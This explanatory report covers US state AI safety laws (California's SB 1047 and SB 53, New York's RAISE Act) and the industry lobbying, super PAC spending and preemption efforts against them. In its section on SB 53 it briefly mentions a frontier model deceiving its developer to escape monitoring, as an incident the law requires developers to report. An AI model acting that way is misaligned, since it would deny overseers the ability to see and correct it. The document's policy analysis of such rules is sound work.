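# Industry opposition to state AI safety laws in the United States after 2024, and how far safety advocates provoked it

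## State AI safety bills and the organized opposition to them

Most AI law in the United States comes from state legislatures, because Congress has passed no general statute on AI. A small share of the state bills addresses the risk that one of the most capable AI models contributes to a disaster, such as a biological attack or a power grid failure. The best known of these, California's SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In the two years after the veto, some AI companies and their investors built a standing political operation against such bills. They funded campaigns against lawmakers who had sponsored the bills, argued that AI rules crush startups, and pressed for federal action to override the states.

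The bills' supporters may have provoked part of the organized opposition, and part might have come from any industry this rich, whatever the supporters did. Judging how much they provoked requires first knowing which bills, advocates and companies were involved.

### Why the states make the law

State legislatures were writing technology law well before the current AI models existed. Kohler's (2024) Carnegie Endowment commentary, *All Eyes on Sacramento*, counted more than a dozen comprehensive state privacy laws since 2018 and described the states as filling "a perceived vacuum of congressional inaction." Chatbots and image generators gave lawmakers much more to regulate. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted fewer than 200 AI bills introduced across the states in 2023 and 1,200 in 2025.

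Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, from June 2026, described wide agreement between the parties that Congress should set rules for AI, but very little work on writing any. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a general AI law needs support from both parties. In a state where one party holds both chambers and the governorship, that party can pass laws without the other's votes. By July 1, 2026, about 61% of the states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had enacted AI laws that year, according to Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

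Illinois's Democratic governor, JB Pritzker, gave a less charitable explanation when he signed his state's safety law in July 2026. He said that many in Washington "are captive to special interests," according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). He may be right, but the Senate's 60-vote threshold and crowded calendar would explain much of the delay even without lobbying.

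Federal politicians have tried to limit state AI laws even though the federal government has done little to regulate AI itself. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules in their place. This was a form of preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, and President Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies (2026).

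### Catastrophic-risk bills among the rest

"State AI law" covers a great many things that have nothing to do with disasters. The main classes look roughly like this:

| Class of bill | What it regulates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | How developers test, secure and report on the most capable models | California SB 53 (2025) |
| Automated decisions | AI in hiring, health care, finance and other choices about people | Colorado's AI Act (2024), since replaced |
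| Chatbots | Notice that the user is talking to a machine; protection of minors; responses to talk of self-harm | Washington HB 2225 (2026) |
| Deepfakes | Forged likenesses and sexual images | Washington SB 5886 (2026) |
| Transparency | Disclosure of training data; labels on AI-made media | California's training data law |
| Health insurance | AI in decisions to deny coverage | Colorado HB 1139 (2026) |
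| Government use | Public agencies' own use of AI | Montana HB 178 (2025) |
| Data centers | Electricity prices, water, permits | Oklahoma's ratepayer protection act (2026) |

Bills on catastrophic risk are a small share of state AI legislation. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) sorted 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. Bills on frontier or foundation models made up 2.9% of their chart, and a separate "AI safety" class made up 5.4%. Government use accounted for 14.6%, and high-risk automated decisions for 11.7%. The combined 8% for the first two classes probably overstates the share of catastrophic-risk bills, since a bill can carry a safety label without addressing mass-casualty harm.

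A catastrophic-risk bill targets mass-casualty or comparably severe harm from the most capable models. It can usually be recognized by its harm thresholds and the duties it imposes. The privacy professionals' association IAPP points to thresholds that cover weapons of mass destruction, or a single incident that kills more than fifty people or does over a billion dollars of damage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found four duties that recur in American and foreign measures: a developer must keep a written safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess its models for dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the risks it finds.

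These duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Legislators have defined these companies differently. SB 1047 used computing power and a training cost above $100 million, while New York's law, as amended in March 2026, uses annual revenue of $500 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). Under either definition, the bills don't directly regulate most AI companies, though startups dispute whether the costs stay with frontier developers.

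Very few of these bills become law. IAPP listed six states where legislators introduced them in the 2026 session, including Republican-led Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Of the six, only Illinois had passed one by early July, making it the third state with such a law, after California and New York. Connecticut adopted only one part of these bills, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

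The target is tiny compared with the money and effort spent opposing it, and much of the opposition reaches well beyond it. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the only state law named in Trump's executive order was Colorado's, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination. An attack on "state AI laws" may have little to do with catastrophic risk, in which case it is poor evidence that safety advocates went too far.

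### The people behind the bills

Safety advocacy is organized work by nonprofits, researchers and donors to pass laws that reduce catastrophic risk from AI. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which in practice means helping to shape it and campaigning for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. Two were safety groups: Encode, which began as a youth organization, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit. The third, Economic Security Action California, works mainly on economic policy.

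Much of the money in AI safety comes from a few wealthy donors who take the risk of human extinction seriously. The largest donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) has funded the Center for AI Safety. Well-known scientists also gave their support, including Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning and called SB 1047 "a bare minimum for effective regulation."

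The two most important legislators are Scott Wiener and Alex Bores. Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53. Bores, a New York assemblyman and former employee of the software company Palantir, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart. Both ran for Congress in the 2026 cycle, so their opponents could campaign against them as well as oppose their bills in committee hearings.

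A newer organization, Public First Action, promotes the same cause in elections. Its head, Brad Carson, defends state laws, but he said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that if Washington found a comprehensive approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order."

Many defenders of the states' authority are not safety advocates, so attributing all resistance to preemption to the safety movement would badly overestimate the movement. The National Conference of State Legislatures opposes any federal override, by executive action or by statute, in a statement that S&P Global (2025) carried. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

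### An industry with several interests

Opposition to the bills varied across the AI industry because companies make money in different ways. A given bill can threaten one company while barely affecting another.

Frontier developers, the companies these laws bind, have split over them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic suggested amendments, got some of them, and gave the bill measured support. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill in 2026 after opposing similar ones, as the startup advocacy group Engine reported in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and high-risk* (2026). OpenAI described this as reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

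Meta and Google train frontier models too, but they also run large consumer services, so bills on chatbots, minors and deepfakes affect them as much as bills on catastrophic risk do. Both have put money into California legislative races, and Meta has also funded political committees in Texas. That spending would be hard to attribute to SB 1047 alone.

Venture investors own stakes in many companies. Andreessen Horowitz, the most politically active of them, holds stakes in OpenAI and many startups, and it speaks for the startups under the name "Little Tech," its term for young technology firms as opposed to large incumbents. Investors have also had an ally in government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto czar when the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

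Chip makers have a less direct stake. Nvidia sells to nearly every AI company, so anything that slows the building of large models reduces its sales, even when a bill places no duty on Nvidia itself. In 2025, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress, according to the watchdog Issue One.

Trade associations need positions that their members can share, and almost all members can support a complaint about the "patchwork", the opponents' name for differing AI laws in many states, which they say are costly to obey together. The members' interests still differ. Engine warned that the common template in California and New York "may suit the largest developers but should worry everyone else," but a frontier developer with a large legal department could welcome that template.

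Anthropic has often taken the other side outright. In February 2026 it announced $20 million for Public First Action, and a spokesman for the group told CNBC that the money could go only to public education on AI policy. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, told NPR that the quarrel "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." Her remark is a fair warning against treating Anthropic as disinterested, though its money still went to the other side.

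### Counter-mobilization

Counter-mobilization is new and lasting political organization by those a law would bind, built to defeat that law and others like it. This definition excludes lobbyists a company already employed, coalitions that dissolve after the vote, and fights over a single bill. "Those a law would bind" has to include the companies' owners, because otherwise the definition would exclude Andreessen Horowitz, which trains no frontier models but did the most to build the opposition.

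Backlash is a related concept in political science. Patashnik (2023) argues in *Countermobilization* that policies provoke it when they impose losses, overreach or challenge existing arrangements. The list of triggers is useful, but the concept is broad enough to cover nearly any political opposition. It also treats the policy as the cause. The cause is disputed for AI bills, so the narrower definition above leaves it open. An organization can meet every condition in that definition and still exist for reasons other than safety advocacy.

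Routine lobbying is easy to mistake for organized opposition to state AI safety bills. Large technology companies would keep staff in Washington and the state capitals even if there were no catastrophic-risk bills, and a rise in their lobbying spending may reflect taxes, chips or copyright.

The definition of organized opposition does not depend on whether critics are sincere. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that SB 1047 would "shackle open-source development," and Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, argued that it rested on underdeveloped science. Li was reportedly developing an AI startup at the time, so motives can be mixed. A well-funded campaign may also use a professor's argument without the professor's involvement, and the argument may be right whether or not the professor is involved.

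Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voter anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress. People who object to a nearby data center may never have heard of SB 1047. Their anger gives AI companies a reason to organize politically that safety advocates did not create.

A company's letter against one bill, however sharp, is lobbying. It creates no organization and doesn't commit the company to a position on the next bill. OpenAI argued in a 2024 letter that SB 1047 dealt with national security and so should be left to the federal government, but it later endorsed a bill in Illinois.

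Leading the Future is the closest real example of a permanent fund for defeating bill sponsors. It runs a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its main funders are Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It started in 2025, had raised $125 million by the end of that year, and works across many states and races. Its funders plainly built it for more than one vote, but it is too early to know whether it will last beyond one election cycle.

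Leading the Future supported the final version of the RAISE Act, and its co-leader Josh Vlasto denies that it opposes state laws. Yet it spent about $8 million against Bores, in large part, CNBC reported, because he had pushed for a stronger version than the one the governor signed. It has also backed far more candidates than it has attacked, so "a fund for defeating sponsors" describes only some of what it does. The group still counts as counter-mobilization, since it punished the sponsor of a strong bill and accepted the law only once it was weaker, but it opposed strict laws of this kind rather than all state AI laws.

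### Timeline

- **February 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047 in the California Senate.
- **September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99–1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **August 2025:** Leading the Future launches.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws; New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
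- **February 2026:** Anthropic announces its $20 million for Public First Action.
- **June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a draft bill with a three-year preemption of state laws, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026); Bores loses his congressional primary.
- **July 2026:** Pritzker signs the Illinois safety law.
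- **November 2026:** Democrats win control of both houses of Congress.

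## The lobbying against SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills requiring the companies that train the largest AI models to plan for catastrophes and publish those plans. The bills differed greatly in strength. SB 1047 would have banned the release of dangerous models and set fines that rose with a model's cost, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. New York's RAISE Act was between the two in strength when it passed, but Governor Hochul got lawmakers to replace most of it with SB 53's language.

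### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could revise the operation counts from 2027, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation or a new law. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the bill's computing threshold, so the bill would not have covered any model on the market at the time.

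Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that set out the conditions for a shutdown and the tests to be run. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million or more in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

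SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026, have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million minimum, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. A paperwork failure that endangered nobody did not trigger these fines. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions.

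### The coalition against SB 1047

The bill had three sponsors. More than 150 organizations and individuals went on record against it, over three times as many as for it, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The opponents included AI companies, trade groups, venture capital firms, members of Congress and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed.

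A tally like this partly measures how well a campaign collects names, and a three-person startup counts as much as Google. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that backed the bill, told Pluribus News that the industry had activated a network of AI companies, even though polls showed broad public support for safety rules. Klein had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because one venture capital firm may hold stakes in dozens of startups and can ask all of them to write.

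Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, warned in a June 2024 podcast that the bill would set a precedent for other states and countries, "essentially a huge butterfly effect." Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, also said that companies need to be heard in Sacramento because other states copy California. That would give investors a reason to fight the bill even if it barely affected their companies. Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups, opposed it too.

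Google, OpenAI and Meta said they supported reasonable regulation while opposing SB 1047. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs." Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, gave the bill a lukewarm endorsement on X.

The legislature still gave the bill final approval on August 29, 2024. Adam Kovacevich, the head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, predicted that Newsom would veto it because the governor saw the tech industry as a "crown jewel of California's economy." Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

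### Which objections the amendments met

Some of the objections were good ones, and Wiener and the committees dealt with several of them between February and August.

The hardest objection concerned misuse by other people. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intends harm, not with a developer who could not have foreseen it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported the bill but explained in its analysis why this was a real problem. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI also said that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of the training data. Under the bill, however, whoever fine-tuned a model would become responsible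 for it only after using almost a third as much computing power as the threshold for a new model. Below that level, the original developer would have to answer for changes that almost anyone could afford to make. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety under those conditions.

The final text reduced this problem but did not remove it. In June the bill still required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk. By August it required reasonable care, a familiar standard from negligence law. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed. A developer still had to test for the risks of later modifications, so it remained partly responsible for what others might do with its model.

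Open-weight developers had a related complaint about the shutdown duty. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and alter it, and they cannot switch off those copies. Committee amendments limited the duty to models and copies that the developer controls, and let developers build the shutdown into their hardware. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) reported that supporters thought the amendments had largely resolved the open-source worries. The amendments did answer the complaint about shutdowns, but supporters were probably too confident about the rest. The ban on unreasonably risky releases still applied to publishing weights, so a company deciding whether to publish would have had to consider misuse that it could never reverse.

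Amendments could do little to answer the objection that national security and the regulation of a national industry were federal matters. The bill's final text did not apply where federal law preempted it, but Congress had passed no such law. Anyone who thought that only the federal government should regulate frontier models would have opposed the bill however strict or weak it was.

Some amendments made the bill stricter. An early version exempted harmless models, but developers had to claim the exemption before training, when there was no model to test. The Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22." The committee agreed that it put developers in an impossible position and removed the exemption, so every developer above the threshold had to meet the full set of duties. The committee also made audits, previously optional, mandatory.

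Some claims about SB 1047 were false. The committee complained of widespread "misconception" and said the bill did not require a state license, ban models above a certain size, impose exorbitant costs on startups, or put a permanent kill switch in open-source models. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed above all that the bill did not apply to anyone who stayed below the spending thresholds and did not run a very large computing cluster.

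The licensing claim was less absurd than the kill-switch claim. From 2028, the committee's June text would have required a developer to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. An opponent could fairly say that this worked a bit like a license, though it wasn't one. The final bill dropped the certificate but kept the annual audit.

### The veto and the lessons people drew

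Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of how people used it. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. But he rejected the argument that California should stay out, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

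Newsom's complaint about size is hard to reconcile with his decision to sign SB 53. That bill kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserved its main duties for companies with high revenue, so it covers small models no better than SB 1047 did. SB 1047's strength and the industry's dislike of it probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggested. A more generous explanation is that he had asked for evidence and set up an expert working group to supply it. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, among SB 1047's best-known critics. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and SB 53 drew on it.

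Kohler and Klaus, writing for the Carnegie Endowment nine days after the veto, drew four lessons. First, opponents should be more specific about how likely and how severe they think the harms are, and supporters about how far they would burden AI development. Second, future bills should keep a "trust but verify" approach, with a mandatory minimum of transparency and care. Third, the debate should take account of existing tort law, which already requires developers to take reasonable care, so SB 1047 would mostly have spelled out that duty. Fourth, audits and annual compliance statements were worth considering again.

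They also thought that supporters had helped cause the opposition. The first version of the bill included penalties for perjury and unfamiliar legal terms that could have harmed open models, which helped make it a target for criticism. The drafting does seem to have contributed, but it can't explain all of the opposition, which was still large in August after Wiener had fixed many of the drafting problems.

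Participants concluded that they should ask for less. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action called 2024 "a huge learning year for everyone." The two laws that followed in California and New York were both much lighter, consistent with thezvi's earlier forecast that SB 1047 was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get."

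### SB 53 and the retreat to disclosure

SB 53, Wiener's second bill, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The bill sets no minimum standard for the framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as "very light-touch." A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large one also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates.

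All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new model, and large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. This is useful because a company may run a dangerous model for months before selling access to it. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Employees who work on these risks get whistleblower protection.

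SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases, its shutdown requirement, its rules for computing clusters and its Board of Frontier Models. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost. Under SB 1047, a repeat violation that hurt someone could have brought a $300 million penalty for a model that cost $1 billion.

Wiener then cut SB 53 further while it moved through the legislature. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller startups, and by September the threshold had risen to $500 million. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, although the governor's working group had stressed independent evaluation. They dropped the bill's whistleblower protection for contractors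 and took away the power of cities and counties to regulate frontier models.

A change that drew less attention narrowed the definition of an incident. A developer now has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the lobbying in both states, argued that this turned an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation." That is mostly fair but slightly overstated, because developers must still report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

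It is unclear who asked for each cut. Wiener did not respond to a public records request from San Francisco Public Press about his contacts with the industry, and legislative officials declined to release the documents. The committee wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns." The cuts do not seem to have been needed to win votes, because the Senate had already passed the bill 37–0 and the committee had passed an earlier version 10–0. Newsom's support was uncertain, but he signed the bill on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

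The committee's September analysis named 56 supporters, including Anthropic, labor unions, children's groups and the University of California, and only nine opponents, four of which would have dropped their opposition in return for amendments. The 56 include three separate entries for Encode and its affiliates, and some groups had not had time to respond to the last changes. Even so, the balance had reversed since 2024, when opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one.

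Anthropic's endorsement was easier to give than its 2024 letter. The company told the committee that the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did, and would keep competitors from cutting back on safety to get ahead. Such a law would require little change from Anthropic while constraining its rivals. The argument may still be right, but the endorsement is weak evidence that the law requires much of anyone.

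Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear on the list under their own names. The objections came from trade groups. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and asked for more. They wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, stronger protection for trade secrets, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also objected to the revenue threshold because it left out small developers, who they said could build dangerous models too, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. The working group had warned against such thresholds for the same reason. This objection fits poorly with the claim that AI safety laws crush startups, since acting on it would have brought more startups under the law.

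### The RAISE Act and the pressure on Hochul

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power. It required them to publish a safety protocol, report incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

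The sponsors, Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, had already made concessions before passage by removing independent audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office believed that existing labor law covered most of what the whistleblower section did. The law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), attributes both removals to Hochul's amendments, but the text the legislature passed contains neither provision.

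The bill met little opposition in the legislature. San Francisco Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters lawmakers received supported it. The trade group NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, lobbied against it unsuccessfully.

New York's procedure gave opponents a second chance. A governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, and can offer to sign it if legislative leaders promise to pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, in the next session. They negotiate these changes in private. For six months after the vote, opponents therefore had to persuade only the governor, who was about to run for reelection.

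By November the same groups were urging Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like it. The American Innovators Network spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in the state, partly on online ads and text messages to voters. Gounardes jokingly suggested that the messages exaggerated the harm the bill would do. He also said that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the talks.

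In December, more than six months before Bores's congressional primary, Leading the Future released an ad attacking him over the RAISE Act. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into a copy of SB 53*, Lapowsky suggested that the timing may have been meant to influence Hochul as well. One person who had seen her proposed changes told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That person was guessing, and wanted a stronger bill. Hochul's spokesperson said that campaign donations don't affect her decisions.

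Both sides raised money for Hochul. Bores co-hosted an event in October that brought in nearly $250,000 for her campaign. Hochul also raised funds in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of the industry group Tech:NYC. It would be hard to show that either side's fundraising influenced her.

Hochul first offered to replace the whole bill with SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) described the offer as take-it-or-leave-it and a veto as likely, because the leaders would not accept a straight copy. The two sides settled on California's text with a few changes to strengthen it, according to City & State (2025). Hochul signed the bill on December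 19, 2025. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The legislature passed the promised amendments in March 2026 and she signed them on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

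The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it, with the Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced it.

| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | As finally enacted, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
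| Copies made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) | Covered if the computing power cost over $5 million | No separate coverage |
| Harm in question | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Unsafe models | Developer may not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk | No ban |
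| Published documents | Safety and security protocol | Safety framework, plus a report with each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 72 hours, but most kinds of incident require actual harm; 24 hours if life is in immediate danger |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules; attorney general can still sue |
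| Registration | None | Large developers file ownership details every two years and pay for the office |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The ban on unsafe releases was the biggest loss. Under the final law, a company can publish test results showing that its model is dangerous and then release the model anyway, as long as it follows its own framework and reports honestly. Supporters of the distillation rule had aimed it at companies like DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models partly on the output of larger ones. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook."

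Still, the law goes further than California's in some ways. The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, repeat violations can cost three times as much, and the new office can demand further reports without going back to the legislature. That last power could matter most if a future governor wants to use it. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors said they had won despite opponents who spent millions to kill or weaken the bill, but they didn't say how far those opponents had succeeded.

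Industry influence doesn't fully explain the final text. Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Hochul may have wanted a law she could defend as already tested in California. Tech:NYC (2025) was still happy enough with the result, and called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy."

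### Whether the opposition shrank or moved

One reading of these three fights is that opposition fell as the bills got weaker. SB 1047 had over 150 opponents on record and SB 53 had nine. Anthropic wrote a cautious letter about SB 1047 but fully endorsed SB 53. In New York, Tech:NYC welcomed the final law, and even Leading the Future came to support it. If this reading is right, companies were objecting to particular provisions, such as release bans, audits and large fines, and legislators who left those out could expect little opposition.

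The other reading is that opponents moved their effort from committee letters to Washington, governors and elections. In the first half of 2025, when SB 53 was already a modest bill, Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that would have blocked it. Leading the Future launched that August and kept spending against Bores after he had accepted a weaker RAISE Act. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs, which mostly support California candidates friendly to the industry.

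The super PAC Leading the Future launched before the last cuts to SB 53, and while the RAISE Act still had its release ban and $30 million fines. San Francisco Public Press nonetheless presents it as the industry's next step after weakening California's law. Its funders could have been reacting to the stronger provisions then in the bills, or they could have wanted a permanent fund whatever the bills contained. The dates do not settle which, and whether SB 1047 gave them the idea is a separate question.

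The lists of opponents are a poor guide to industry opposition, because they record only who wrote to a committee. Almost nobody wrote to New York's legislature against the RAISE Act, but its opponents still got most of what they wanted from the governor. Meta is not on the list of opponents of SB 53, but it put $65 million into super PACs that same year. Not all of that money was a response to SB 53, but Meta was clearly still interested in state AI laws.

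Each reading is probably true of some organizations. Trade associations and some frontier developers seem to have softened their opposition once the bills required little more than large companies already did. Andreessen Horowitz is harder to fit into that account, because it fought SB 1047, helped fund both the ads against the RAISE Act and the super PAC that campaigned against Bores, and kept going as the bills got weaker. A legislator who proposes a milder bill can therefore win over much of the industry and still face well-funded opposition at the next election.

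## “Little Tech” and whether the bills burden startups

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) kept fighting AI safety bills as they got weaker, usually arguing that such laws crush startups, which it calls "Little Tech." The argument had some merit against SB 1047 and against the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. It is much weaker against the laws that California and New York eventually enacted, because those put most of their duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue.

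### Two meanings of “Little Tech”

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) made "Little Tech" a political program in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on July 5, 2024. The firm's two founders called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups and promised to support politicians who sided with startups and oppose those who didn't, regardless of party.

Nearly all their complaints were about the federal government. They said agencies had used investigations and threats against blockchain companies, pressed banks to drop disfavored founders, and stopped large companies from buying startups. They also said that federal defense and intelligence buyers favored incumbents, and that a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains (increases in the value of assets that the owner hasn't sold) would "absolutely kill" startups and the venture capital industry. The complaints included only one line about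 AI, a warning that regulators were about to treat it the way they had treated blockchain.

The essay names no state AI bill. The founders must have known about SB 1047, because it was five months old by then and a partner at the firm had attacked it on a podcast in June. Crypto and taxes seem to have been among their main complaints about government, and the firm seems to have applied the "Little Tech" label to state AI bills later.

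A month earlier, Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, had used the same words to ask for something quite different. In *Why YC went to DC*, Tan (2024) described a trip to Washington to "be the voice of little tech." He wanted the government to require the largest companies to make their products work with those of smaller rivals, stop them from favoring their own products on their platforms, and ban noncompete agreements. Y Combinator had already signed a letter supporting an antitrust bill against self-preferencing, according to *More Than 35 Tech Companies Come Out in Support of Klobuchar-Grassley Legislation*, from Senator Klobuchar's office.

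*Testimony of Garry Tan* (Tan, 2025), given to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025, describes a Y Combinator startup that could detect deepfake phone fraud but had to change its business because the dominant platforms denied it technical access. In written answers after the hearing, Tan (2025) praised Europe's Digital Markets Act, which restricts what the largest platforms can do, as "a leading example" of protection for small companies. Andreessen and Horowitz, by contrast, had called the EU "regulation-crazed."

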